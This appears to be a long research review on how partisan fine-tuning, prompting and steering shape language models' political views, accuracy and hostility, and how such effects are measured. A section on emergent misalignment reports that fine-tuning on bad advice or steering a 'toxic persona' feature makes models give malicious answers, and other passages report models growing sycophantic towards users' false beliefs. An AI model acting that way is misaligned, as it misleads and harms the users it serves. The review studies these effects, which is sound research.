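Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model treats text as coming from one of two kinds of writer. Free-market writers prefer taxes on consumption 80 percent of the time and longer prison sentences 70 percent of the time. Egalitarian writers hold each view 20 percent of the time. If the model starts by giving the free-market writer a weight of 0.3, it supports longer prison sentences with a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35. Each answer in favour of consumption taxes is four times as likely to come from the free-market writer. After three such answers, that writer's weight is about 0.96, and the probability of supporting longer prison sentences has risen from 0.35 to 0.68, although no example mentioned prisons. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps and does not carry out this calculation, but the result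 could look similar.

The music experiments in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* support this account. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 100 conversational answers about music from an imagined conservative, working-class country fan. The model's own answers then moved 0.30 to the right on criminal justice and 0.31 on the environment. On the Pew questions, it ended up 0.058 closer to Republicans than to Democrats, a bigger change than training on economics had produced. Musical taste has little logical connection to environmental policy, but both may reveal something about the speaker.

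Tone matters as well as content. When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in the tone of a typical chatbot without changing their content, the mean shift shrank from about −0.20 to −0.13, and the share of extreme answers fell from 28 to 2 percent. The explanation predicts this, because a chatbot's tone suggests that the writer is still an assistant.

The researchers found a similar effect outside politics when they trained a model on accurate food-safety advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine. The model's answers about weather lore and archaeology became much more credulous, and it challenged users less when they held dangerous false beliefs about their health. The answers may have seemed more credulous partly because the model picked up the magazine's tone, not because it changed what it treats as true, but tone alone would not explain why it corrected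 users less.

A single left-right scale inside the model could also explain much of the economics result. Training on one subject would push the model along the scale, shifting its views on everything else. This explanation fits less well with the results of training on another dataset, which contains answers from a snobbish lover of classical music. The model moved 0.19 to the right on relationships but 0.08 to the left on the environment and 0.10 to the left on politics outside the West. Its views on criminal justice did not clearly change. Gemma 3 showed a similar mixture after the same training, moving 0.14 to the left on the environment and 0.06 to the right on relationships. A music professor could plausibly hold such a mixture of views, but it would be an odd result for a left-right scale.

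The idea that the model infers a writer does not explain some results. In the prompting experiment, the prompt included five right-leaning economics answers, which should be good evidence about who is speaking, and an instruction to keep the same values on every subject. The model's views on other subjects still hardly changed. Recognising the writer may therefore not be enough, and fine-tuning may also have to weaken the default assistant persona.

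Training on economics also changed how often the models chose right over left as a direction. On questions such as which way to turn at a fork, the starting model chose right 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 49.0 percent for the model trained on right-leaning economics and 36.1 percent for the one trained on left-leaning economics. The same models showed no change in preference between east and west. Free-market economists presumably don't turn right more often than other people, so some of the shift may come from a shallow association between the political and directional meanings of "right".

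One can also easily imagine a writer who fits the results after seeing them. If the classical-music model had moved right on the environment, one could have called it a traditionalist. A stricter test would use surveys of real classical-music fans to predict the model's views before training. Terry came closest to this by choosing his questions in advance and predicting a direction for each model, but his prediction failed. A list of team names may give too few clues about its writer, but this explanation also came after the results. Graham and colleagues say in their slides on *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* that they do not yet know the mechanism, although they think the models adopt specific personas.

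### Evidence from inside the models

The best evidence for personas from inside models comes from research on harmful behaviour. When developers fine-tune a model on bad advice about one subject, such as car repairs, it can start to give malicious answers about others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From about 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 that had become most active after training on bad advice and steered the model with each one.

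One feature, named "toxic persona", had the strongest effect on the behaviour. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. Some reasoning models trained to give bad advice referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features with similar effects in four open models. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models give harmful answers up to 62 percent of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already learned from its original training. But a villain is an unusually vivid character, and neither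 study looked for more ordinary ones, such as a conservative economist or a country-music fan.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained four small models on the six-subject data from the guns experiment. They made a left-wing and a right-wing version of each model for each subject, then measured which neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers, differed most between the two. About 4 percent of neurons differed strongly on all six subjects, and the researchers call these general political neurons. Under 1 percent were specific to one subject.

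The researchers then copied the activity of these neurons from a right-wing version of the model into the starting model as it answered. Copying the activity of the general neurons moved its answers to the right on all the subjects, while copying that of the specific ones mainly affected the subject they belonged to.

Freezing the general neurons during training reduced the spread to other subjects, while freezing randomly chosen neurons did not. Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of about 20 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, this figure appears to be the absolute drop in the average cross-topic shift, from 0.63 to 0.42, which is a relative reduction of about a third. By either measure most of the spread remained, so other parts of the network must also contribute to it.

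These neurons are weaker evidence that the model infers a writer than they may seem. Zhang and colleagues selected them by comparing left-wing and right-wing models, so they would also find shared neurons if the model had a single left-right scale and no representation of particular people. Repeating the experiment with the classical-music model could help separate the two explanations. If its leftward shift on the environment and its rightward shift on relationships came from the same neurons, the single-scale explanation would be hard to defend.

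How strongly a model learns a persona may largely determine how far it spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, then measured how often they did so on others. Across many training settings, the two rates followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

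Here Φ⁻¹ is a standard statistical transformation that stretches out rates near 0 and 100 percent, and a and b are constants for each pair of subjects. Roughly the same line fitted all five models, though it predicted a new model's flattery much better than its unsafe answers. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the size of the adapter mostly moved a model along the line. These changes therefore reduced the spread to other subjects mainly by making the model learn less of the intended behaviour.

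Training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe answers. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.37 when the researchers trained the last three layers and 0.63 when they trained the first three. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference, and the models flattered users about as often on new subjects as on the one in the training data. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test political personas, so it is unclear which of these patterns a partisan outlook would follow.

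The training context may matter too. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a behaviour learned under one system prompt spreads more widely to other contexts when the persona active in training is close to the model's default persona. Training the model first without a system prompt brought the two personas closer together, and behaviours it later learned under other prompts spread further. A party outlook learned under a special instruction, as in the experiments by Paschalides and colleagues, may therefore stay more closely tied to that instruction than one the model learns as an ordinary assistant.

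## What partisan training does to accuracy, reasoning and hostility

Besides changing a model's opinions, partisan training can affect how well it reasons, how often it repeats false claims and how it talks about opponents. Korver and colleagues measured these side effects in their April 2026 audit. They tested two models fine-tuned on PoliTune's preferred and rejected answers, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and seven models that were only prompted to act as a left-wing or right-wing person. The seven included the same Llama and Mistral models, so each fine-tuned model can be compared with a prompted version. The others ranged from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to GPT-4.1.

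Korver and colleagues measured political position with the Political Compass Test and with three model judges, which rated answers to direct political questions. Fine-tuning and prompting both moved Llama and Mistral in the intended direction, but the prompted versions tended to end up further left than the fine-tuned ones, whichever side they were meant to take. They think this is because a prompted model keeps some of its left-leaning default, while training changes that default.

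They conclude that fine-tuning aligns models more effectively than prompting, but this applies mainly to the right-wing versions. The models lean left by default, which helps when they are meant to sound left-wing, so among the left-wing versions the prompted models tended to move further in the intended direction than the fine-tuned ones.

### Logic and truthfulness

Korver and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models' reasoning with questions on formal logic and logical fallacies from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models.

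| Correct answers | Left-trained | Starting model | Right-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.2% | 61.1% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.0% | 50.6% | 26.6% |

Each question has four options, so right-trained Mistral did barely better than guessing. Llama's score hardly changed after right-wing training but fell ten points after left-wing training, so neither side's data was consistently worse. Some of Mistral's drop may come from the format of its answers rather than poorer logic, because a model trained to write paragraphs of political opinion might stop giving its choice in the form the test expects. Fine-tuning did harm compared with the starting model, but Korver and colleagues report no logic scores for the prompted models, so their results don't show whether it did more harm than role-play.

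They did test truthfulness in both groups, using 259 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, such as where Barack Obama was born. A program marked an answer correct if its meaning was closer to an acceptable answer than to a false one. The fine-tuned models generally lost more accuracy than the prompted ones, especially on the right, and right-trained Mistral again did worst. However, left-wing training improved accuracy on the politically sensitive questions, on subjects such as religion, stereotypes and conspiracies.

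Korver and colleagues also report that stronger alignment goes with lower truthfulness, but they base this on correlations (−0.51 to −0.60) with political scores that run from left to right. The correlations therefore show that more right-wing models gave fewer accepted answers to sensitive questions, not that strongly committed models on both sides were less truthful.

Some false answers may also be what the training was supposed to produce. If a third of a group believes a conspiracy theory, a model that represents the group accurately should endorse it about a third of the time, but TruthfulQA will count every endorsement as an error. Researchers would need to compare the model's false claims with the group's own to tell accurate representation from damage caused by the training. This explanation doesn't apply to errors in formal logic, where there is no political position to represent.

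### Is poor data to blame?

Korver and colleagues suspect that poor training data lowered the scores, since the data came from social media posts that nobody had checked for accuracy. They did not test this, and both fine-tuned models used data from the same source. Their results suggest that data quality can't be the whole explanation, because the right-leaning data that sharply lowered Mistral's score left Llama's almost unchanged. The models also weren't trained directly on clumsy posts, because a larger Llama model had written PoliTune's answers in fluent prose. Llama 3 8B may have needed less adjustment to imitate text from its own model family, but that wouldn't explain its ten-point loss after left-wing training.

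*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that quality can matter. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on different sets of tweets, repeated some of its assistant training, and tested it on school science questions that it had to reason through step by step. They defined junk tweets in two ways, first by length and popularity, and then by GPT-4o-mini's judgement of the content.

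| Training tweets | Science score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.2 |
| Long, with no likes, replies or shares | 72.1 |
| Short and popular | 57.2 |
| Rated high quality | 76.6 |
| Rated junk | 67.7 |

After training on junk, the model more often skipped steps in its reasoning. Replacing a fifth of the low-rated tweets with high-rated ones brought the score back to 77.6, but replacing a fifth of the short, popular tweets with long, unpopular ones raised the score only to 64.1. Further assistant training restored only part of what the model had lost.

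Xing and colleagues used plain next-token training on tweets, which is closer to CommunityLM's method than to PoliTune's use of DPO on a larger model's prose. They did not select the tweets for their politics. Their results make data quality a plausible cause of the losses in the audit, but they can't explain why Llama and Mistral responded so differently.

Persona training can reduce accuracy even when it has no partisan content. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to be warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models agreed with users' false beliefs more often, particularly when the user sounded sad.

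### How the models treated opponents

Korver and colleagues measured bias against opponents in two ways. They had models complete sentences about 40 invented Americans, describing each person once as a liberal and once as a conservative. An example is a 26-year-old marketing associate in Miami who lives with her grandmother. Each set of completions received a score:

sentiment = 10 × (share positive − share negative)

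The bias is the difference between the scores for the two labels. The models also completed sentences about well-known politicians, and model judges rated the completions for anger and toxicity from 0 to 10.

In the table below, positive numbers mean that a model treated its own side better than its opponents. For the left-wing models, the table reverses the published signs so that the rows are comparable.

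| | Sentiment: fine-tuned | Sentiment: prompted | Anger: fine-tuned | Anger: prompted | Toxicity: fine-tuned | Toxicity: prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, left | 0.50 | 1.62 | 2.74 | 4.20 | 2.41 | 4.04 |
| Llama, right | 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Mistral, left | 1.25 | 3.25 | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Mistral, right | 0.50 | 2.50 | −0.19 | −0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

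The fine-tuned models were less biased in how they treated ordinary people in all four comparisons. Towards politicians, fine-tuned Llama was less hostile than prompted Llama, though the difference was large only on the left, and Mistral's results were mixed. The smallest differences probably mean little, since the judges' ratings correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.47 for anger and 0.51 for toxicity). A score near zero could mean that a model was polite to both sides or that it insulted them equally.

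Hostility may be related to persuasion. The researchers asked 192 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, how far they agreed with statements on abortion regulation, universal healthcare and a carbon tax. Participants answered before and after reading an argument by one of the models. Models with higher anger and toxicity scores changed opinions more (a correlation of 0.64 for both). But those scores came from the sentences about politicians, so the correlation doesn't show that angry arguments persuaded people. The three models with the strongest left-wing bias (both left-wing versions of Llama and the prompted Gemma 3) also showed the largest gap between their effects on Democrats and on Republicans. A campaign that wants to win over opponents might therefore do better with a less hostile persona.

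### Training on partisan tweets

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, 2024) seem to have found the opposite, that partisan training makes models much more hostile. They fine-tuned 12 small models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families (2019 to 2022) on the Democratic and Republican tweets from CommunityLM. Each model completed sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", and a classifier labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

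The researchers measured two biases, adjusting for sentence length and variety of vocabulary:

in-group solidarity = odds that a "We are" sentence is positive / odds that a "They are" sentence is positive

out-group hostility = odds that a "They are" sentence is negative / odds that a "We are" sentence is negative

Partisan training raised the odds ratio for in-group solidarity from 1.86 to 4.61 and the odds ratio for out-group hostility from 1.83 to 6.50. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and the odds of something with probability p are p/(1 − p). Both ratios were about 1.7 in ordinary web text written by people.

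Hu and colleagues say that after training, sentences were 361 percent "more likely" to be positive and 550 percent "more likely" to be negative, but these percentages refer to odds, not probabilities. If 20 percent of "They are" sentences were positive, an odds ratio of 4.61 would mean that about 54 percent of "We are" sentences were positive, or 2.7 times the share.

The ratios also don't show whether a model praises its own group more or the other group less, but readers can work this out from tables in the study's preprint, first posted in 2023. The numbers below are the odds after training divided by the odds before.

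| | Positive sentence | Negative sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "We are" | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| "They are" | 0.4 | 7.2 |

In-group solidarity rose because the models became less positive about "them", not because they became more positive about "us". They became more negative about both groups, but far more so about "them". One Republican model, for example, wrote of "the evil Democrats who have failed America".

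To test whether particular sentences caused this, Hu and colleagues retrained the smallest GPT-2 model after removing positive sentences about "we", negative sentences about "they", or both. Removing half of them made little difference. Removing all of both kinds reduced the two biases to about the original model's level or below. Developers can therefore prevent much of this hostility by filtering the data, but the resulting model would imitate partisans' tweets less accurately.

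### Why both findings can be true

Hu and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with itself before training, while Korver and colleagues' claim about lower bias compares fine-tuned models with models told to play a partisan. Training can make a model more hostile than it was and still leave it less hostile than a model told to play a partisan. In the audit, for example, Llama's anger at conservative politicians exceeded its anger at liberal ones by 0.08 points before training, 2.74 after left-wing training, and 4.20 with a left-wing prompt.

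The right-wing results are harder to reconcile. Neither fine-tuning nor prompting made Llama or Mistral write much angrier text about liberal politicians than about conservative ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found that training on Republican tweets increased both biases more than training on Democratic tweets did. The training data may explain some of the difference, because the tweets contained partisans' own insults, while PoliTune's answers came from an assistant model. The tests also differed. Hu and colleagues' prompt "They are" invites a complaint about an unnamed group, while a sentence about a named politician can be completed with a neutral fact. Most of the models Hu and colleagues fine-tuned had no assistant training, and in their wider comparison of 77 models, those with such training tended to produce less hostile text. Neither study varied the data, the test and the type of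 model separately, so it's impossible to say how much each contributed.

It is also unclear why role-play produces so much hostility. A persona prompt may produce a caricature of a partisan, angrier than most real ones, but Korver and colleagues did not compare the models with people. Studies also differ on which side's personas are more hostile. In the audit, the angriest personas were left-wing, but *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) found that conservative personas were more hostile to out-groups, while liberal ones were warmer towards their in-group.

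Filtering out hostile sentences may not be enough either, since dry economics answers led GPT-4.1 to give extreme answers about minorities. Hostility may also be hard to remove from a model after training. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026), Prama and colleagues looked for the internal connections that contribute most to "us versus them" bias in four models, including Llama 3 8B. Disrupting those connections reduced the bias more than disrupting random ones, but also substantially worsened the models' grammar judgements, common-sense reasoning and prediction of ordinary text. Fine-tuning changed which connections contributed most to the bias. The overlap between the connections behind bias and those behind general abilities might help explain why partisan training can affect reasoning as well as attitudes, though the researchers did not test partisan training.

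### Steering as an alternative

A direct comparison of prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning would show which gives the best persona with the least damage. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) describes such a comparison for 50 behaviours, but reports scores only for prompting and steering, not for fine-tuning.

A model judge scored how strongly each answer showed the requested trait, from 0 to 100. Steering Llama 3.1 8B worked slightly better than prompting it for personality traits such as extraversion (90.8 against 87.9), but much worse for recognisable types such as a pirate or a vegan advocate (67.1 against 88.7). A political persona is probably more like the vegan advocate, because it needs a set of arguments as well as a temperament.

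Steering also damaged the answers more than prompting did. Their average relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. These averages cover all the trials, and both scores fell as steering became stronger, so a carefully chosen strength might do less harm. Steering too strongly also weakened the trait itself. Bas and Novak's results are a reason to prefer prompting to steering for complex personas, but they don't show how either compares with fine-tuning.

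### Personas as content moderators

A political persona can also affect a model's decisions. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave six models persona prompts and asked them to identify hateful content. To choose the personas, they had each model take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, then selected 400 per model with extreme results.

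On general hate speech, the personas barely changed the text models' overall accuracy, which went from 80.8 to 81.3 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. But they did change the kinds of errors the models made. Llama 3.1 70B caught 83.5 percent of hateful statements with left-libertarian personas and 73.8 percent with right-authoritarian ones, but it also flagged more harmless statements with the left-libertarian personas.

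The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which the dataset's creators had labelled hateful. These are some of the shares that Llama 3.1 70B recognised as hateful:

| Target of the post | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

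Personas on each side were better at recognising abuse aimed at their own side. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, left-wing personas flagged more posts than right-wing ones, whoever the target was. A general difference in strictness could explain the smaller model's results, but not those of the larger models, where the side that did better changed with the target.

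Civelli and colleagues used only prompts, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning would have the same effect, or how large it would be. They do show that stable overall accuracy is poor evidence of impartiality, which matters for fine-tuned models too. Research by Feng and colleagues (2023), which Civelli and colleagues cite, gives some reason to expect a similar problem after training. It found that political leanings models acquired from their training data led them to treat identity groups unequally in later tasks. Running the same 688 posts through PoliTune's models and their starting models would directly test the effect of fine-tuning.

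## What fixed datasets and single questions can and cannot show

Studies that use fixed datasets and single questions can have three limits, each with a different remedy. The training data may be out of date. The training examples may be only one exchange long, so that none of them shows a group member answering an objection. The test may score only the first answer to each question. A common criticism treats these limits as one problem and concludes that we can learn little from this research about how a model would behave over a long conversation. But newer posts would not make a test any longer, and a researcher can hold a twenty-turn conversation with a model trained on single tweets from 2019.

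Eight fine-tuning studies compare as follows. "By 2024" means only that the data can be no newer than the study.

| Study | Training data | Period | One training example | Test | Later turns scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Partisans' tweets | January 2019 to April 2020 | One tweet | Tone of continuations of a short prompt | No |
| Chalkidis and Brandl | European Parliament speeches | 2009 to 2023 | Debate title and one speech | 22-statement questionnaire | No |
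| Chen and colleagues | Partisan answers by GPT-4 | By 2024 | Question and answer | Questions on six subjects | No |
| Agiza and colleagues | Answers based on social media posts | By 2024 | Question, preferred answer, rejected answer | Five prompts, Political Compass Test | No |
| Suh and colleagues | Pew survey results | By 2025 | Group, question, split of answers | New survey questions | No |
| Pazzaglia and colleagues | Reddit comments | By 2025 | Comment and reply | One reply to each of 48 comments | No |
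| Paschalides and colleagues | Politicians' statements, platforms, bills | By 2025 | One question, ranking, gap or bill | Questionnaire, rankings, 1,000 bills | No |
| Graham and colleagues | Slanted economics answers | By 2026 | Question and answer | Questions on ten other subjects | No |

The criticism of the tests applies to all eight, since none scored what a model said after someone replied to its first answer. The criticism of the training examples applies almost as widely, since only the Reddit data shows one person responding to another, and it stops after one reply. *DEBATE* (2025) takes a different approach. It uses records of 708 discussion groups, has fine-tuned models simulate whole discussions, and checks whether the models' opinions change and converge as the people's did. But it studies how people influence each other, and a committed partisan is supposed to resist influence.

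The eight studies didn't test whether the trained outlooks last through a conversation, so their results aren't evidence that the outlooks collapse. The same fine-tuned weights produce the twentieth answer as the first, so an outlook could persist even if none of the training examples were long. It could also weaken, because by the twentieth answer the model is also responding to nineteen earlier exchanges, and its original assistant training may have more influence on how it handles them. Researchers can measure this kind of persona drift only by testing models in long conversations.

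Every dataset eventually becomes old, but a fixed date can be useful. Jiang and colleagues' tweets end on 10 April 2020, and the survey they used for comparison ran from 10 to 18 April, according to EBanks and Jain. That is a very close match, and newer tweets would have made it worse. Chalkidis and Brandl's data has a different problem, because their models blend fourteen years of positions, some of them from after the 2019 election that the questionnaire was written for.

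### How a group's text ages

A model goes out of date as the group's views change, and the resulting error can be large even if the model was perfect at first. Suppose a model reproduces a group's 60/30/10 split exactly, and the group then moves to 45/35/20. The Wasserstein distance between the model's split and the group's new one is 0.125. That is larger than the total error of 0.106 that fine-tuned Llama 2 7B had on Suh and colleagues' test with other Pew surveys. Suh and colleagues leave open how a model could capture opinions that change over time.

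More general research on how language models age gives some idea of what to expect. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, tested models on tweets from a different period than their training data. The models were consistently worse at recognising names and detecting hate speech, but not significantly worse at classifying topic or sentiment. Further training on text from the test period did not help. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) summarises earlier studies in which the decline varied greatly between subjects and tasks and also affected larger models.

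If personas become outdated in the same way, their remarks about particular politicians and events should do so first, while their general tone lasts longer. But these studies measured how well models label or predict text, not whether they hold a group's views. *Time Waits for No One!* (2021) is closer in subject because one of its tasks is to identify political affiliation from tweets dated 2015 to 2020. A direct test would train a persona on one year's posts and compare it with surveys of the same group in each later year. It would also have to separate changes in members' views from changes in the group's membership, because the partisan balance of posting on Twitter shifted considerably between 2020 and 2024.

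Retraining may not be the only way to keep a persona current. In *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026), simulated users based on Mistral 7B received information about what real users had been exposed to. Their average opinion closely followed the real one through a validation period, on datasets about COVID-19 and an election. Older mathematical models of opinion, which mostly average people's views, missed much of the variation. Adding recent posts to the input might therefore work for a while, although following a population's average is easier than reproducing one group's reasons.

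### Objections to the Political Compass Test

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* gives the best reason to distrust the test as a measure of fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned four models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on four neutral and four political datasets. They paired neutral datasets with political ones, such as film reviews with news articles, and mathematics problems with political questions and answers. They then collected 2,693 completed tests, using ten wordings of the instruction and various sampling settings.

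Sampling settings such as temperature hardly affected the scores, but the wording of the instruction and fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning moved the social score of all four models and the economic score of three. Neutral text produced a significant shift in 26 of 32 cases (four models, four tasks and two axes), and political text did so in 24. The researchers point out that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, and they doubt that a test is valid if a model's scores shift after training on such text.

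Differences in the data explain most of the apparent conflict between this result and the finding that training on guns or economics shifts a model's views on other subjects. The researchers did not choose their political datasets to argue for one side, and with the news articles, the models learned to label an article's leaning, not to adopt it. Chen and colleagues and Graham and colleagues, by contrast, used datasets whose answers all took the same side, and compared left-wing and right-wing versions.

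Counting significant shifts also ignores their direction. Fine-tuning on general conversations and fine-tuning on political conversations both shifted Llama 3's social score, but in opposite directions. The two resulting models ended up 2.25 points apart on a 20-point axis, so the content of the data clearly mattered in this case.

The factor analysis is a much bigger problem for studies that compare one partisan model with its starting model on this test alone. Small shifts are particularly doubtful, such as the 0.03 that Chen and colleagues found for Llama 2 after right-wing training on one subject. Without a version trained on neutral text, we can't tell whether the political content of the training contributed to that shift.

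Older complaints about the test are also that its scoring formula is secret and that it forces respondents to choose an answer. The factor analysis cites Röttger and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models' answers flipped when the format forced them to choose, and changed again with slight rewording. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) instead takes its questions from the World Values Survey, varies the prompts, and scores open-ended answers.

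Incoherent answers can also make a model look moderate. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that models without assistant training scored near the centre on three political questionnaires, while three other methods found a very mild left lean. It suggests that incoherent answers may have added noise to the questionnaire results. Fine-tuning that only made such a model more coherent could then appear to have changed its politics.

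A model's answers to even a reliable questionnaire may not predict what it would decide about a real proposal. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put 75 policy questions to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss National Council. The further left the politicians were, the more the models tended to agree with them. But when Barmettler asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, they were centrist and inconsistent across languages. Two of them voted No on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. A persona that gives a party's answers on a questionnaire might likewise vote against the party on an actual bill, which is a good reason to include a test like Paschalides and colleagues' 1,000 bills.

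Results also depend on what the researchers vary. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models with twelve ideological persona prompts and with no persona prompt. The prompt explained 88 percent of the variance in economic scores and 93 percent in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3 percent of either. The paper cites a study by Sakhawat and colleagues that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questions, in which the choice of model explained over 90 percent of the variance. The two results are compatible, but they mean that a fine-tuned persona could look very stable across questions and still change completely under a different system prompt.

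### Refusing to answer and holding a view

Most questionnaires don't let a model decline to answer. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, made declining part of the measurement. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B into a liberal and a conservative version each. All six models then responded freely to 105 statements, 105 times per statement. Another model, Mistral Small, sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". The models declined at these rates:

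| | Starting model | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

Wachter and colleagues analysed refusals and opinions separately, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the properties of the questions along with those of the people answering. For refusals, the standard form of their model is

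probability of declining = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to decline, β is the level of θ at which it would decline a given statement half the time, and α is how sharply the statement separates models that often decline from those that rarely do. If α is 2, a model with θ one unit above β declines 88 percent of the time, and a model with θ one unit below it declines 12 percent of the time. A related formula places the remaining answers on a left-right scale, where both starting models fell between their liberal and conservative versions.

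Fine-tuning had therefore both made the models express opinions and changed which ones they expressed. A test that counts refusals as neutral can't separate these effects. Suppose a model declines 92.6 percent of the time, and its remaining answers are 70 percent left-wing and 30 percent right-wing. On Chen and colleagues' scale from −1 to 1, it scores about −0.03. Training that only stopped the refusals would move it to −0.40, which looks like a large shift to the left.

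Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less biased than earlier studies suggested, but their refusal rates support only the narrower claim that GPT-3.5 seldom took a position on these statements. Its left-right score is based on the 7 percent of responses in which it took one, and those may not be typical of what it would have said had it answered the rest. Newer models also refuse less often in at least some settings. Bućan and colleagues report a refusal rate of only 1.19 percent when the prompt explicitly allowed refusals, though they had mostly told their models to play a partisan.

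### Test questions and real questions

Few people ask a chatbot how strongly it agrees with a proposition. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares questionnaire results with models' responses to 104 real queries from chat logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. The researchers made 520 pairs, each matching a query with a response that expressed a particular value or trait, and measured the probability that each model gave to each response. They conclude that the questionnaires misrepresent how the models behave. The study covers values and personality, so it is only indirect evidence about political tests.

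Models may also be able to recognise a test. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that models distinguished between templated and real political prompts more sharply and consistently than human annotators did. A model that can do this could answer the two kinds of prompt differently.

Two studies from the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections show how much a question's form can matter. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes a test in which the research studio Convovo told models to name one candidate, without hedging, in nearly 500 races. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

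The other study, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), did use ChatGPT. It describes a Princeton audit in which people asked election questions through their own accounts. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate. The studies don't contradict each other, because they used different questions and set-ups. A model that shows a lean in nearly every forced choice may still rarely recommend a candidate to users.

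### Do earlier conversations change the answers?

The Princeton researchers mainly tested whether ChatGPT's memory, which draws on a user's past conversations, affects its political answers. They recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, each participant sent the same questions four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates, the Trump administration, voting advice and local election news. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans) and were not shown which answers had used memory.

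ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing else changes, so the researchers subtracted that variation:

memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting

The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes the further result that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

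Some individual changes were much larger. One Michigan Democrat, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. But a single pair also reflects the ordinary variation in ChatGPT's answers, so the average is better evidence. The researchers call their analysis preliminary and say the numbers may change.

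These results show that a test in a fresh account can miss how an assistant adapts to its user, but for ordinary ChatGPT the effect was small on average. They are weaker evidence about a model fine-tuned to be partisan, because a partisan persona is supposed to keep its views whoever is asking. Each answer was also a reply to a single question. Past conversations affected the answers through memory, but no participant argued with ChatGPT over several turns as part of the test.

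### Bias in model judges

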